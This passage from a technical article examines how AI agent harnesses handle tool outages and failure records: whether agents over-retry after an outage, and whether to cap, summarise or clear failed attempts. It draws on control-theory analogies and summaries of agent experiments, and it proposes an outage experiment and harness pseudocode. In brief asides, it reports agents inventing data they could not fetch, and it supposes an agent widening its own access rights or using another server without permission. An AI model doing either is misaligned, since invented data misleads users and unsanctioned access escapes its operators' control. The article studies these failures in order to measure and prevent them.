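No published experiment shows that an agent's excess lasts longer after a longer outage, but none was designed to test this. An agent that doesn't show this pattern isn't winding up, though it may be responding to pressure or copying its mistakes.

### Dead ends in a puzzle game

*LongPuzzleBench* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on six puzzle games played through screenshots, clicks and drags. In one, Bolt Unscrew, the player frees boards by moving screws into empty holes, and loses the level once every hole is full. The game doesn't indicate the loss. Further moves stop working, just as more effort has no effect on a saturated valve, but the player can remove the obstacle by restarting the level.

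The researchers restored 24 lost boards from seven levels and let GPT-5.6 Sol continue from each for five minutes. They repeated this with a message saying that the board required recovery, and again with a message that also named the restart button.

| Message | Restarted promptly | Recovered | Blamed a missed click | Completed the level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 24 | 8 of 24 | 16 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
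| Board needs recovery | 22 of 24 | 23 of 24 | 3 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Board needs recovery, use the restart button | 22 of 24 | 22 of 24 | 5 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

In most runs without a message, the model treated the rejected moves as bad clicks and tried other targets. In seven of the eight runs where it recovered unaided, it had worked out that the holes were full. The model therefore knew how to restart but often failed to see that it needed to. It never restarted on 12 boards that it could still win.

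In a smaller follow-up with Sol and two other GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, the message raised recoveries from 7 to 16 out of 18. It didn't help in another game, Nut and Bolt, where none of the three models recovered in any of 27 trials. *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in agents that operate desktop software. The agents rarely undid an error on their own, but succeeded more than ten times as often when their explicit task was to restore an earlier state.

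Continuing to play a lost board is futile, but windup concerns what happens after the restart. Of the 45 Sol runs that recovered after a message, 34 reached another dead end, typically about two minutes and eight accepted actions later. Most of them made visible progress first.

Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the record of the failed attempt was the cause. They took boards that an agent had lost and restarted, and let agents try again with no history from before the restart, the full history, or a failure summary that the agent had written. The main study had 72 retries by Sol, and a follow-up with all three models had 54. None of the 126 retries completed the level.

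The time limit makes that zero less informative. No run in the dead-end study took more than 24 actions in its five minutes, and the known solution to the first level takes 16 moves. The way the retries failed is better evidence. In the main study, 79% of retries ended in exactly the same dead end as the earlier attempt, and agents with the full history returned to it at least as often as agents without that history.

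In the follow-up, 16 of 18 retries with the full history returned to the old dead end, as did 15 of 18 with a summary and 12 of 18 with a cleared history. These differences could easily be due to chance. When the researchers repeated 15 of the retries, eight ended differently.

Clearing the history did not prevent the failure, so the history alone can't explain it. The agents seem to have made the same misjudgement afresh from the same board. On the first level, 10 of 12 retries followed the same path to a dead end with 20 of 24 boards still attached. When one hole was left, 55 of 73 moves filled it and lost the level. In 28 of those 55 cases, the agent had predicted in its stated reason that the move would free a board.

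The record also contained little that could have helped. All 24 summaries in the main study attributed the failure to execution or missing observations, and none identified the lack of holes. Fifteen included instructions for the next attempt to resume the failed plan.

A stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, also persisted for a while. In a version of the test that let it run code, it lost one level five times without removing a board, then cleared it on the eighth attempt. The human player also reached a dead end on that level, but changed the opening and won on the third attempt.

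These experiments can't settle whether agents wind up, because the researchers didn't vary how long an agent stayed stuck. The plan was also wrong both before and after the restart, unlike an upload that fails during an outage, which is the right action once the server is back. By contrast, the "desperate" signal in Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell once a shortcut had worked, though the model had found a way around the obstacle.

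### When a tool fails and later works again

*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) reports the closest existing test of an outage. Agents had three groups of scheduling tools, A, B and C, that did the same job, but only one group worked at a time. Calls to the other groups failed without explanation, and the agents got no notice when the working group changed. Group A worked for the first 15 turns and B for the next 25. In some runs A then came back, after an outage of 25 turns. In others C worked for 25 turns before A came back, so A was out for 50.

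The table covers the 25 turns after A returns, with 16 runs for each model and schedule. It counts only calls to the three groups.

| Model | Calls to A after 25 turns out | Calls to A after 50 turns out | Turns using all three groups after 25 turns out | Turns using all three groups after 50 turns out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-V2.5 | 82% | 80% | 3% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53% | 52% | 3% | 6% |
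| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 74% | 64% | 0% | 1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52% | 46% | 13% | 32% |

If agents built up an aversion to A during the outage, they should have used it less after a longer outage, but the share of calls to A fell by only 1 to 10 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.8, which Ye tested in just six runs, made 97% of its calls to A after 50 turns without it. However, an agent that had stopped calling A early would have seen few extra failures during the longer outage.

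The unnecessary calls look more like windup. GPT-5.5 called all three groups in 32% of turns after the long outage, up from 13%. But C had also worked in the meantime, which gave the agent another group worth trying. For a fairer comparison, Ye started from the same saved sessions, at the end of C's turn, and restored either A, which had been out for 50 turns, or B, which had been out for 25. GPT-5.5 used all three groups more often when A returned (32% of turns, against 20% for B), but MiMo did so less often (10% against 28%), so the length of the outage had no consistent effect.

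GPT-5.5 may simply have lacked clear information about which tools worked. When failed tools returned a message that they were temporarily unavailable, it used all three groups in 17% of turns instead of 32%, though only five runs had this message. Ye also scored each run by multiplying the shares of calls that went to the working group after each change. An instruction to reuse the last tool that worked, and to switch groups after a failure, raised GPT-5.5's average score from 0.14 to 0.86, but MiMo's only from 0.13 to 0.15.

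Ye's design doesn't show whether an agent would give up a workaround that still works. Whenever A came back, the group that had replaced it stopped working, so the agent had to stop using it.

Some models can reverse course after a single error. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) describes sessions in which a rule changed without notice, accuracy dropped to near zero, and the models then recovered at once. The researchers selected these sessions because accuracy on the trial after the first error was above chance, so the result doesn't show how often models switch this quickly.

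Agents can also do too little once an obstacle has gone. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) gave open models temporary errors, such as a dropped connection, after which repeating the same call should work. Five of the six models in their first study repeated the call in at most 37% of cases, and one never did. The sixth, Llama-3.1-8B, repeated it in 98%.

In a small test with a coding agent, a data service permanently refused access. Qwen3-8B still made 7.7 requests on average and Qwen3-32B made 3.8, and in some runs the agent invented the data it could not fetch. The agents kept trying while the obstacle was in place, but access never came back, so the test had no recovery period in which to look for overshoot.

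### Habits and old lessons

Behaviour that worked before can also continue after it stops being useful. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, had agents complete a task with a tool, silently changed one detail of the tool, and gave them a similar task. When the documentation left out what a value meant, agents with outdated experience succeeded in 23% of the final tasks, compared with 63% for agents with no experience and 100% for agents whose experience was still valid.

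The harm grew with the number of earlier tasks, although these agents had accumulated successes rather than failures. This would look like windup in an experiment that recorded only the length of the history and the size of the later error. An agent that uploads files through a second server during an outage could likewise keep doing so out of habit after the outage ended, and a longer outage would give the habit more time to form.

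Lessons from failure can persist too. In *Sentry*, Ji, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied an agent that ran on the small model Qwen3.5-9B and kept a file of advice from earlier tasks. Removing the lessons about failures raised its average reward in a shopping simulation from 0.335 to 0.391 and its completion rate on web tasks from 56% to 64%. In one shopping run with such lessons in its context, the agent found a matching product but kept comparing alternatives and never bought it.

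Ji and colleagues attribute the harm to lessons that stay in context when the failure they describe isn't happening. This is the best evidence that a failure record can keep affecting behaviour when the failure is absent. They didn't test whether more failures produced lessons with a longer or stronger effect, so the evidence doesn't show accumulation.

### An outage experiment

Most benchmarks of tool failure measure whether the agent finishes the task. For example, *Beyond Function Calling* (Tian, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on tasks with recoverable tool faults, and the best model solved 51%. An agent that kept making needless calls after a fault had cleared could still pass such a test. To detect windup, an experiment has to follow the agent for some time after the obstacle has gone.

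Suppose an agent has to upload one new file in each round, and the server goes down for 3, 6, 12 or 24 rounds. In every round, the harness sends the same neutral request and allows the same number of calls. The server then works normally for 40 rounds. Measurement starts when the agent first sees an upload succeed, because it may not know before then that the server is back.

At that point, the experimenter saves the state of the server and files and has different agents continue from it. Each agent sees the successful upload and has the same files left to upload.

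| Agent | Record it receives | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced | Its full record of the outage | Shows the behaviour to explain |
| Fresh | None | Shows what the present situation alone produces |
| Informed | One sentence giving the length of the outage | Separates reasonable caution from the effect of a long record |
| Length control | An equally long record of successful uploads | Separates failures from context length |
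| Fewer errors | The full record with all but three errors replaced by neutral text | Separates visible errors from outage length |

Branching from a saved state is practical. Ji and colleagues did it at 200 points in agent runs, giving help to only one of the two branches each time. Bang and colleagues warn that two states can look identical on screen while a hidden file differs, so they replay the original run's remaining actions to check that the outcome is the same. The experimenter should run this check before comparing agents.

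The recorded failures should also come from the agent itself. When Xu and colleagues added a single checking step to a handwritten history, agents copied the check, which removed most of the harm from outdated experience. A researcher who writes a tidy record of twelve failures might remove the effect in the same way. For the same reason, the record for the length control should come from the same agent working with a functioning server.

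The main version should offer no substitute for the server, since an agent may be sensible to keep using a substitute that works. A second version could add one and leave it running after the server returns. *Bench2Robust* (2026) distinguishes cases where retrying can work, cases where the agent must switch tools, and cases where no path remains. Adding a condition where the server never returns would show whether the agent can tell a temporary outage from a permanent one.

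The excess is the number of calls the experienced agent makes in each round minus the average for fresh agents, summed over all rounds after the restoration. It may be negative if the agent has given up. The duration is the number of rounds before the agent's calls return to the fresh agents' normal range and stay there for three rounds.

Budget needs its own measure, such as workers started or new tokens written, but not input tokens, which grow with the transcript. Scope needs a scale fixed in advance, for instance:

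- 0 for an ordinary upload
- 1 for a duplicate upload
- 2 for using another server without permission
- 3 for changing settings or access rights
- 4 for deleting or overwriting files

We can test these measures on the earlier example harness before applying them to a model. That harness runs up to four workers, depending on a level that rises with failures and falls with successes. The next table shows the results we should expect, with and without a cap of four on the level itself.

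| Outage (rounds) | Duration without a cap | Extra worker-runs without a cap | Duration with a cap | Extra worker-runs with a cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 rounds | 6 | 3 rounds | 6 |
| 6 | 6 rounds | 15 | 3 rounds | 6 |
| 12 | 12 rounds | 33 | 3 rounds | 6 |
| 24 | 24 rounds | 69 | 3 rounds | 6 |

Windup predicts that the excess lasts longer after a longer outage, with no cap on its duration. The increase need not be one for one. In the tank, each extra step of outage added four steps of overshoot.

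If the agent is copying, the effect should depend on the errors it can see. With only three errors visible, it should behave much the same after 24 rounds of outage as after three. Windup predicts this too if the accumulated error is stored only in the transcript, so the experimenter also has to look at which actions the agent takes. An agent that copies its earlier upload call will succeed now that the outage is over and has no reason to make extra calls, while a wound-up agent would make more calls than the task needs or take more drastic steps.

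If the agent is simply persistent, its behaviour should not depend on the length of the outage or the number of visible errors. If the persistence comes from how the model reads the present situation, as it seems to in Bolt Unscrew, the fresh agent will behave like the experienced one and the measured excess will be zero. If the informed agent matches the experienced one, knowing how long the server was down is enough to explain the behaviour.

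The experiment could be small. If durations vary between runs with a standard deviation of about three rounds, 20 runs at each of the four outage lengths would estimate the slope with a standard error of about 0.04. That would give roughly an 80% chance of detecting a slope of 0.12, or about one extra round of excess for every eight rounds of outage. Each model would need its own 80 runs with the full record, plus runs for the comparison agents. Pooling models could hide an effect, since results for GPT-5.5 and MiMo moved in opposite directions in Ye's test.

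## Does capping, summarising or clearing the failure record help?

Shortening the failure record can stop a model from copying its old mistakes, but it can also remove information the model needs to avoid them. Experiments support keeping a short, correct account of why an attempt failed. Removing the attempt helps mainly with models that tend to copy, and removing it without leaving an account can increase repetition.

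Engineers limit a controller's store by bounding it or by overwriting it with a chosen value. Agent harnesses have rough counterparts to both.

| Remedy | Usual trigger | What stays | What goes | Counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding window | Every new turn | The last N turns | Everything older, including early discoveries | Clamping |
| Cap on stored attempts | A failure beyond the cap | The task, successful steps and the last few failures | Older failures | Clamping |
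| Summary in place of the transcript (compaction) | A nearly full context window, or a failed attempt | Whatever the summary includes | Exact wording and any detail the summary misses | Resetting to a chosen value |
| Fresh session | A new task, or a decision that the session has gone wrong | The task description and the files | The whole conversation | Resetting to zero |

Resetting the store to zero has a drawback even in the tank. If the purely integral controller's store were reset when the water returned, the level would take ten steps to reach its target instead of three, because the controller would have to find the right valve opening again.

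When the harness applies a remedy also matters. Twelve error messages of 500 tokens each fill only 3% of a 200,000-token context window, so a harness that waits until the window is nearly full to act would leave them in place long after the server had recovered. None of the four remedies affects numbers that the harness keeps outside the prompt, such as the worker level.

### A window on the running sum

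Sinha and colleagues tested a sliding window on Gemma3 12B in the running-sum task, where earlier mistakes make later ones more likely. The window kept only the N most recent turns in the model's context. The smaller N was, the longer the model ran without a mistake.

A fixed window suits this task because each reply contains the running total. If the total is 141 and the next word stands for −20, the answer is 121, whatever happened before. A window of one turn is therefore enough, as long as the dictionary stays in the prompt. Sinha and colleagues point out that a fixed window only works for tasks of this kind. An agent repairing software might learn on its second turn that a file is read-only and need that fact on its thirtieth. With a window of ten turns, it would have to rediscover this, probably by failing again.

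The test also doesn't show that the missing errors caused the improvement, because a smaller window also shortens the context, and long contexts lower accuracy even when they contain no errors. If only the share of wrong answers in view mattered, a window would not lower the error rate in the long run, because the share inside the window would on average be the same as in the full history. The gain must therefore come from having less text or fewer total errors in view.

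Asking the model to recheck its total at every turn worked less well. Gemma3 models that reasoned step by step did better at first, but the checks filled their context sooner, and their accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking.

A cap on stored attempts may need to be very low. In Gumaan's tests of small models, the first record of a failed call raised the log-probability (natural log) of the model writing that call again by 17.4 on average. In the two models he tested with repeated failures, a second failure of the same call added 3.3 and a third added 0.7. Cutting three records to one would have removed less than a fifth of the effect. A cap might do more when the failed attempts differ from one another, but the results on wrong drafts were mixed in that case too.

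### Cleaning up wrong drafts

A harness can ask the model to clean up a failed attempt instead of deleting it. Cheng and colleagues tried two versions of this as a remedy for contextual drag. In one, the model revised each wrong draft before using it. In the other, it first wrote a general strategy for the problem without relying on the draft, then kept only the steps of the draft it judged correct and useful.

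The table averages their results over six open-weight models. The wrong-draft column comes from prompts with no instruction to check the draft, because the prompts with cleaned drafts had none either.

| Task (hard subset) | No draft | Wrong draft | Revised draft | Filtered draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMMT 2025, competition mathematics | 59.2% | 48.6% | 59.3% | 57.5% |
| GPQA-Diamond, science questions | 54.8% | 28.9% | 36.0% | 54.4% |
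| CRUXEval-I, reasoning about code | 69.1% | 52.1% | 62.2% | 60.9% |

Filtering brought the average almost back to its clean level on mathematics and science, but not on code. Revising did so only on mathematics. Results varied widely between models. On the mathematics problems, GPT-OSS-20B scored 45.8% with filtered drafts, down from 58.6% without a draft, while Nemotron-32B scored 92.0%, up from 80.4%. Cheng and colleagues conclude that neither method restores clean performance in every setting, and point out that both rely on the model's unreliable judgement of the draft.

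Cleaning also at least doubles the cost of inference. The same money could pay for independent attempts and a majority vote, which worked well for GPT-OSS-20B. A cleaned draft would have to beat the majority vote, not just a single clean attempt.

Cheng and colleagues also trained GPT-OSS-20B to start again when it found a mistake in a draft. They used 40,000 examples of reasoning that identified a draft as wrong and then solved the problem without referring to it, and 40,000 of reasoning that confirmed a correct draft and reused its answer. On the AIME 2024 subset, accuracy with a wrong draft rose from 17.5% to 40.6%, compared with 51.9% without a draft. On the other three mathematics sets, it rose by only 2 to 7 points, to between 19% and 28%, whereas the untrained model scored 40% to 59% without a draft. The trained model was also worse at using correct drafts.

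When the prompt left out the instruction to check the draft, the untrained model roughly matched the trained one on the AIME 2024 subset and outscored it on the HMMT 2025 subset, 42.3% to 27.8%. These are the only two sets where a comparison is possible. A harness designer should therefore review the prompt's instructions for handling old attempts before trying cleaning or training.

### Starting again from a clean context

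Programmers often deal with a confused coding assistant by opening a new session. *autoregressive queens of failure*, an undated blog post, recommends using one context window per task and opening a new one as soon as the agent misbehaves. It argues that anything in the window can influence every later answer, and that only a new window removes it. The post offers no measurements. It mainly concerns material left over from unrelated tasks, which is a better reason to start fresh than a single failed call.

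Gumaan tested an automatic version in which the harness deleted each failed call and its error message, then let the model continue. He compared this harness with five others, using one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on 24 simulated office tasks for up to six steps each.

| What the harness did after a failed call | Tasks solved | Failed calls that repeated an earlier failed call | Runs that ended in a loop |
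|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the call and its error | 42% | 31% | 29% |
| Kept both, with an instruction not to repeat failed calls | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| Replaced both with a short description | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| Deleted both | 33% | 80% | 67% |
| Kept both and blocked exact repeats | 42% | 8% | 12% |
| Used the description and blocked exact repeats | 33% | 7% | 4% |

Deletion produced by far the most repetition. The model always chose the most likely next token, so when the harness restored the prompt that had led to the failed call, the model wrote the same call again. Some randomness would weaken this effect, which is also how independent attempts at a mathematics problem reach different answers. A fresh session needs either that randomness or new information to avoid repeating the call.

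Repeating these calls was a mistake because the calls themselves were wrong, unlike an upload that failed only because of an outage. A clean start is therefore more useful for an agent that drifted from a good plan during an outage than for one whose plan was bad from the beginning.

The short description included the tool's name and the kind of mistake, such as a badly formatted argument, but not the call itself. Across the six small models in Gumaan's main experiment, it removed 76% of the increase in the failed call's log-probability. In the two models with which he tried both, simply stating that the first attempt had failed removed slightly more, so the benefit came from leaving out the call rather than from explaining the mistake.

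But less repetition didn't lead to more solved tasks. The model often wrote prose when the task needed a tool call, and no change to the record could fix that. Telling the model not to repeat failed calls raised the number of solved tasks from 10 to 14 without clearly reducing repetition, and Gumaan does not claim to know why. The experiment used one very small model and 24 tasks, so the large difference in repetition is more trustworthy than these small differences in success.

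### Remembering which options have failed

A clean start also erases the record of what the agent has already ruled out. Anand, Wang and Du (2026), in *What Structurally Breaks an Agent?*, measured how much that knowledge helps in a simulation that used short scripted programs, not language models. Each program had to complete eight operations by finding the right code for each among four or eight options. A wrong code used up one of the program's allowed errors but changed nothing else. One program guessed afresh every time, while another remembered which codes had failed for the current operation and avoided them.

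Remembering raised the success rate from 1.27% to 6.54% when eight errors were allowed, and from 78.56% to 100% when 56 were allowed. The 100% was guaranteed, because eight operations with at most seven wrong codes each can't produce more than 56 errors.

If there are b codes, a program that remembers its failures needs an average of (b + 1)/2 tries per operation, compared with b for a program without memory. With eight errors allowed, nearly all of the benefit of memory came from the easier version with four codes, where the exact chance of success is 13.6% with memory and 2.7% without. With eight codes, the chance is below 0.1% either way.

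The useful record is a short list of failed codes, which the program no longer needs once the operation is complete. It works because a wrong code stays wrong until then. An agent facing an outage can't assume that a failed action will keep failing. If it rules out uploading to the server, it excludes the action that will work once the server is back.

A list of failed calls in the prompt would also show a small model text it tends to copy. The harness can keep the list outside the prompt instead. In two of Gumaan's harnesses, whenever the model was about to complete a call that had already failed, the harness blocked the final token. Exact repeats fell from 31% to 8%, and the remaining repeats were malformed outputs rather than valid calls. This is a good way to handle calls that are themselves wrong, but it would also block a legitimate retry after a dropped connection.

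### What happens when the failed call disappears from the conversation

Models may also need the failed call to make sense of what they should do next. Woo and colleagues studied this in 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. After a tool failed, the model received a note that gave the call, the error message and one sentence of guidance. Depending on the error, the guidance was to repeat the call, to correct it, or to stop and tell the user. The note's wording was the same in three arrangements:

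- the failed call and its result stayed, and the note followed as a new user turn
- the harness removed the call and its result, and added the note to the end of the user's earlier message
- the harness removed the call and its result, and sent the note as a new user turn

When an error was permanent, Llama-3.3-70B correctly stopped in 95% of cases with the ordinary error message and no note, in 100% with the first arrangement, and in only 2% with the second. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B also kept calling tools under the second arrangement. It stopped in none of 60 cases even with an added order not to call any tool again, but in 59 of 60 when a new user message followed the failed call.

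Unlike the first arrangement, the second removes the failed call and leaves out the new turn. The third arrangement helps to separate the effects of these two changes. On average, it scored 3.8 points below the first in the seven smaller models and 1.9 points below in the six larger ones. Both differences fall within the 5-point margin that Woo and colleagues had decided in advance to treat as equivalent.

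A serious failure in one model could fall within that margin. If one of the seven smaller models had completely lost its ability to stop after permanent errors, the average over all models and error types would have fallen by only 4.8 points. Among the six larger models, such a failure would have lowered the average by 5.6 points, well above the 1.9 observed. So for Llama-3.3-70B, the new turn probably repaired most of the damage even without the failed call.

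Without the two Llama models, the first two arrangements had almost the same average score, so a harness designer who tested only Qwen models could easily have missed the problem.

Woo and colleagues also inserted errors into histories from real coding sessions. The harness always sent the note as a new user turn, so only the presence of the failed call varied. Qwen3.6-27B chose the right next action in 57.8% of cases with the failed call and 45.6% without it. For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the figures were 55.6% and 51.1%. Only the first difference was statistically significant, and it was no longer significant under stricter scoring.

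The note itself mattered much more. With only the ordinary error message, the two models chose the right action in about 23% and 21% of cases. This comparison favours the note, since it contained the right answer, but it suggests that working on a correct explanation will usually help more than working out whether to delete the call. When the harness moved an error into a note without the guidance, two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters stopped far less often after permanent errors. A bare statement of failure may prevent copying, as it did in Gumaan's models, but still give the model no reason to stop.

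### Should errors stay in the context?

Developers give opposite advice on whether to keep failures in the context. Woo and colleagues cite a 2025 guide from the makers of Manus, an AI agent, which recommends keeping failed actions there so that the model has evidence of the failures and stops repeating them. According to Gumaan, *Why Retrying Fails*, which modelled contaminated attempts, recommends clearing the context before a retry.

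The Manus guide also recommends only adding to the context, to reduce cost. A server can reuse its computation for the unchanged beginning of a prompt, but if the harness edits an early message, the server has to reprocess everything after it. This argument is weaker for a failure that has just happened, because little text follows it. In the real coding histories, the server had to reprocess a median of 965 tokens when the harness removed the failed call and 1,081 when it kept the call and added a note.

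Results from Gumaan's small models contradict both pieces of advice. Seeing a failed call made the models more likely to write it again, and deleting it made one of them repeat itself even more. The advice to keep errors has better support for stronger models. Wrong drafts did little harm to GPT-5 in mathematics, so hiding them would gain little. Pakhomov and colleagues' results also favour an accurate record over one that conceals the mistake.

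Much of the dispute comes from treating a failed attempt as a single item, to be kept or deleted whole. The wording of a bad command can mislead a model that copies earlier text, but the error message may show why the command failed, and the result may show what it changed.

These experiments concern copying and recovery from errors. None followed an agent after an outage ended, so they can't show whether clearing a transcript shortens overshoot. The nearest evidence comes from LongPuzzleBench, where agents often returned to the same dead end after a restart even when their history had been cleared.

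### Keep the lesson, drop the attempt

The rule that best fits this evidence is to keep what the failure taught and drop the attempt itself. For an agent that spent ten minutes trying to upload a file, the harness could replace the twelve commands and error messages with a note such as this:

> Uploads to server A failed 12 times between 14:02 and 14:12 with "connection refused". As of the last check at 14:12, the file had not reached the server and no settings had changed.

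The note takes up perhaps 60 tokens instead of several thousand. It contains no command to copy and no urgent wording, and its times show that the information may be out of date. When an upload succeeds, the harness can replace the note with a line recording the success.

Dropping the attempt is best supported for small models and for models whose scores drop sharply when they see a wrong draft. With a stronger model, adding the note and leaving the attempt in place may be enough. In either case, the note should come as a new turn after the failure.

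The rule fails if the lesson is wrong. In some of the failed runs that Sinha and colleagues examined, the agent noticed a failure but blamed the wrong cause, which misled its later plans. The agents' summaries in LongPuzzleBench had the same weakness. Suppose the server rejected the file because it was too large, but the agent wrote in its summary that the server was down. In the next session, the agent would wait for the server to recover, and the error messages that could have corrected the mistake would be gone. It is safer to record the exact error, keep any explanation separate, and save the full log in a file that the agent can open.

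Software that writes the lesson can also be wrong. Woo and colleagues built a version that inferred each error's type from its wording and added guidance only when the match was reasonably certain. On ToolMaze, a benchmark of tool failures, it gave the right guidance for 29.8% of the visible errors, the wrong guidance for 3.9% and none for the rest. It still raised the success rate on those errors by 14.2 points in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points in larger ones. A comparison program that was given the exact type of every fault raised it by another 17 to 19 points, though it also delivered its guidance differently. On a second benchmark, Loud/Quiet, neither program had a measurable effect.

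The clearest benefit came in the small coding test where a data service permanently refused access. In all 12 runs with the correct note, the agent made one request, reported the problem and invented no data. Without the note, Qwen3-8B reported the problem in 67% of its runs and Qwen3-32B in 50%.

A summary can also be correct but incomplete. A failed attempt may leave a partly uploaded file or a changed setting that remains after the conversation is gone. If an agent gave itself wider access rights while trying to upload the file, and the summary mentions only the refused connection, the agent has no reason to revoke those rights in the next session.

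## Can a loop stop counting failures that the agent cannot affect?

A harness can leave failures that the agent cannot affect out of its counters if it can recognise them, but recognising them is the hard part. Leaving them out corresponds to conditional integration, while telling the agent how far the result fell short of the request corresponds to back-calculation. In the best available test, naming a fault helps agents a great deal, but other experiments show that agents may ignore it or recover almost as well without being told.

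### Sorting failures before counting them

A harness can sort failures by what would remove them.

| Class | Example during an upload | Response | Raises the counters? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transient | Dropped connection | Repeat the same call | Yes |
| Fixable | Wrong file name | Correct the call | Yes |
| Beyond the agent's power | Server down, usage limit reached, permission refused | Pause or ask someone | No |

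The counters include everything the harness derives from past failures, such as the retry count, the number of workers and the urgency of the next reprompt. The Claude Code session that continued through 253 "usage limit" errors needed only the last row of this table, because the error message identified the limit.

A harness that leaves out failures the agent cannot affect should still keep the counts it already has. Suppose a difficult file has raised the worker level to three before the server goes down. The file is still difficult after the outage, so the harness should resume at level three. Resuming at level one would discard information from failures that the agent could affect.

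A dropped connection and a ten-minute outage can produce the same first error, so the class of failure often becomes clear only with repetition. Software engineers handle this with a circuit breaker, which stops calls to a service after repeated failures. In *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents*, Bholani (2026) proposes a breaker for each of an agent's tools. Calls go through while the breaker is closed. When the tool is down, the breaker opens and the harness looks for another route. After a cooling-off period, the harness sends a single probe. If the probe succeeds, the tool's share of calls gradually returns to normal, to avoid overwhelming a server that has just recovered.

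Bholani tested only the rerouting, not the breaker, in 19 constructed scenarios. The router handled all of them correctly with 9 calls to a language model, while an agent that consulted the model at every step needed 123.

### Reporting what was delivered

Engineers have used back-calculation since at least 1967, according to *Optimal PID and Antiwindup Control Design as a Reinforcement Learning Problem* (2020). The method feeds back the difference in "attempted versus applied control input", as *Safe Supervisory Control of Soft Robot Actuators* (2022) describes it. For an agent, the attempted input might be an upload of three files, and the applied input might be the one file that reached the server.

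The harness has to measure the second part, because a reply can be misleading. If a request times out, the file may have arrived even though the confirmation did not, and a retry would create a duplicate. *Bench2Robust* avoids this problem by assuming that a call that returns an explicit error has changed nothing. With a real server, the harness should check which files are there before retrying.

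In a controller, a fixed formula uses the reported gap to reduce the stored error. An agent's harness can correct its own numbers the same way, but it can only give the model the gap as text, which the model then has to interpret correctly.

### A harness that does both

The following pseudocode combines the two methods with a circuit breaker. The loop starts unpaused, with the level at 1 and the streak at 0.

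```
each round:
    if paused past the deadline: report to the user and stop
    if paused and no probe is due: wait for the next round
    if streak == 0: saved = level

    requested = agent's next action (1 worker if paused, else `level` workers)
    reply     = run(requested)
    delivered = check the server itself
    kind      = classify(reply, delivered)

    if kind == SUCCESS:
        if paused: level = saved
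        else:      level = max(1, level - 1)
        paused = false
        streak = 0
    else if kind == REFUSED:
        stop this route and ask someone who can grant permission
    else if kind == BEYOND or paused:
        paused = true                  # the level stays as it is
    else:                              # TRANSIENT or FIXABLE
        level = min(4, level + 1)
        if kind == TRANSIENT: streak = streak + 1
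        else:                 streak = 0
        if streak == 3: paused = true

    if delivered differs from requested:
        tell the agent both, the kind of failure and the time of the check
```

The harness may at first classify an outage as a passing fault and count its failures, so it saves the level at the start of each streak of failures. When a probe succeeds, the harness restores the saved level, which removes what those early failures added.

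In the earlier example, the server was down for 12 rounds. The unprotected harness used 42 worker-runs during the outage and another 45 on the next 12 uploads. Suppose the new harness receives only connection errors and sends a probe every fourth round while paused. It uses six worker-runs in the first three rounds, then one in round 7 and one in round 11. The server returns in round 13, and the next probe succeeds in round 15. From then on, one worker per round is enough, so 12 uploads take 12 worker-runs.

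The drawback is a delay of two rounds, which could have been three if the server had returned just after a failed probe. An outage of 24 rounds would add three more probes but leave no excess afterwards. The fixed interval avoids the long idle period that doubling the wait could cause.

### Does naming the fault help?

Tian and colleagues tested this with tools they had deliberately made unreliable. For example, some calls timed out, and some tools no longer matched their documentation. After the first failed call, models most often called the same tool again, in 44% to 76% of runs. Models that retried more often were not clearly more accurate, since retrying helps with a timeout but not with outdated documentation.

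On 200 tasks, the researchers gave five models a second chance after a failure. Ten more rounds without an explanation raised accuracy by 3.5 to 11.5 percentage points. A brief hint about what was wrong with the tools raised it by 25.5 to 35.5 points, recovering roughly 60% to 80% of the accuracy lost to the faults. GPT-5.4-Mini solved 84.0% of the tasks with the hint and 52.0% with the extra rounds.

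The gain probably overstates what a harness could achieve. The researchers planted the faults and knew what to put in the hint, whereas a harness has to work out the cause from the same errors that confused the agent. The message in LongPuzzleBench that raised recoveries from 8 to 23 of 24 boards also came from researchers who already knew the boards were lost.

These tasks also couldn't show whether agents stop when they should, because every task had a solution. *Bench2Robust* includes hopeless episodes alongside those that call for retrying or switching tools, and fixes the type of each episode in advance. Otherwise luck can distort the score, because an agent that retries everything looks skilful if the faults happen to clear, while one that makes a sensible choice looks bad if they don't.

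The researchers used the hopeless episodes only in training, though, and never rewarded a correct stop. The underlying benchmarks give credit only for completed tasks, and the researchers worried that rewarding agents for stopping would teach them to give up early. Their results are therefore about retrying and switching, and don't show whether an agent can recognise a failure it cannot affect.

For the solvable cases, they added advice to the prompt of Qwen3-4B, a small model. The advice included estimated recovery rates for each tool and type of error, a list of alternative tools, and rules on when to retry, verify data or hand the task over. On 402 customer-service tasks with faulty tools, the success rate rose from 20.1% to 36.9%. In one run, token use rose by more than half.

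Most of the benefit came from the fixed parts of the advice, which were the rules and the list of alternatives. On the full set of 1,339 tasks, these added 10.5 points without the measured recovery rates, while the rates alone added 1.7 points. A harness designer who knows the tools may therefore get much of the benefit from a short handwritten guide.

### Is it the information that helps?

A message about a fault also interrupts the agent, and the interruption might help regardless of the message's content. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, tested something close to this with Qwen3-14B in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. At one point in each run, they replaced the agent's current observation with one from two actions earlier. Four actions later, they continued the run from the same state both with and without help.

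One form of help was a refresh, in which the harness ran an extra "look" command and showed the agent the result. Another version ran the command but hid the result. On the 65 tasks where both were possible, the full refresh raised the success rate by 13.9 points and the hidden refresh raised it by 10.8. The difference is two tasks (95% confidence interval −4.6 to 10.8 points). Eight of the ten tasks that the full refresh rescued also succeeded with the hidden refresh.

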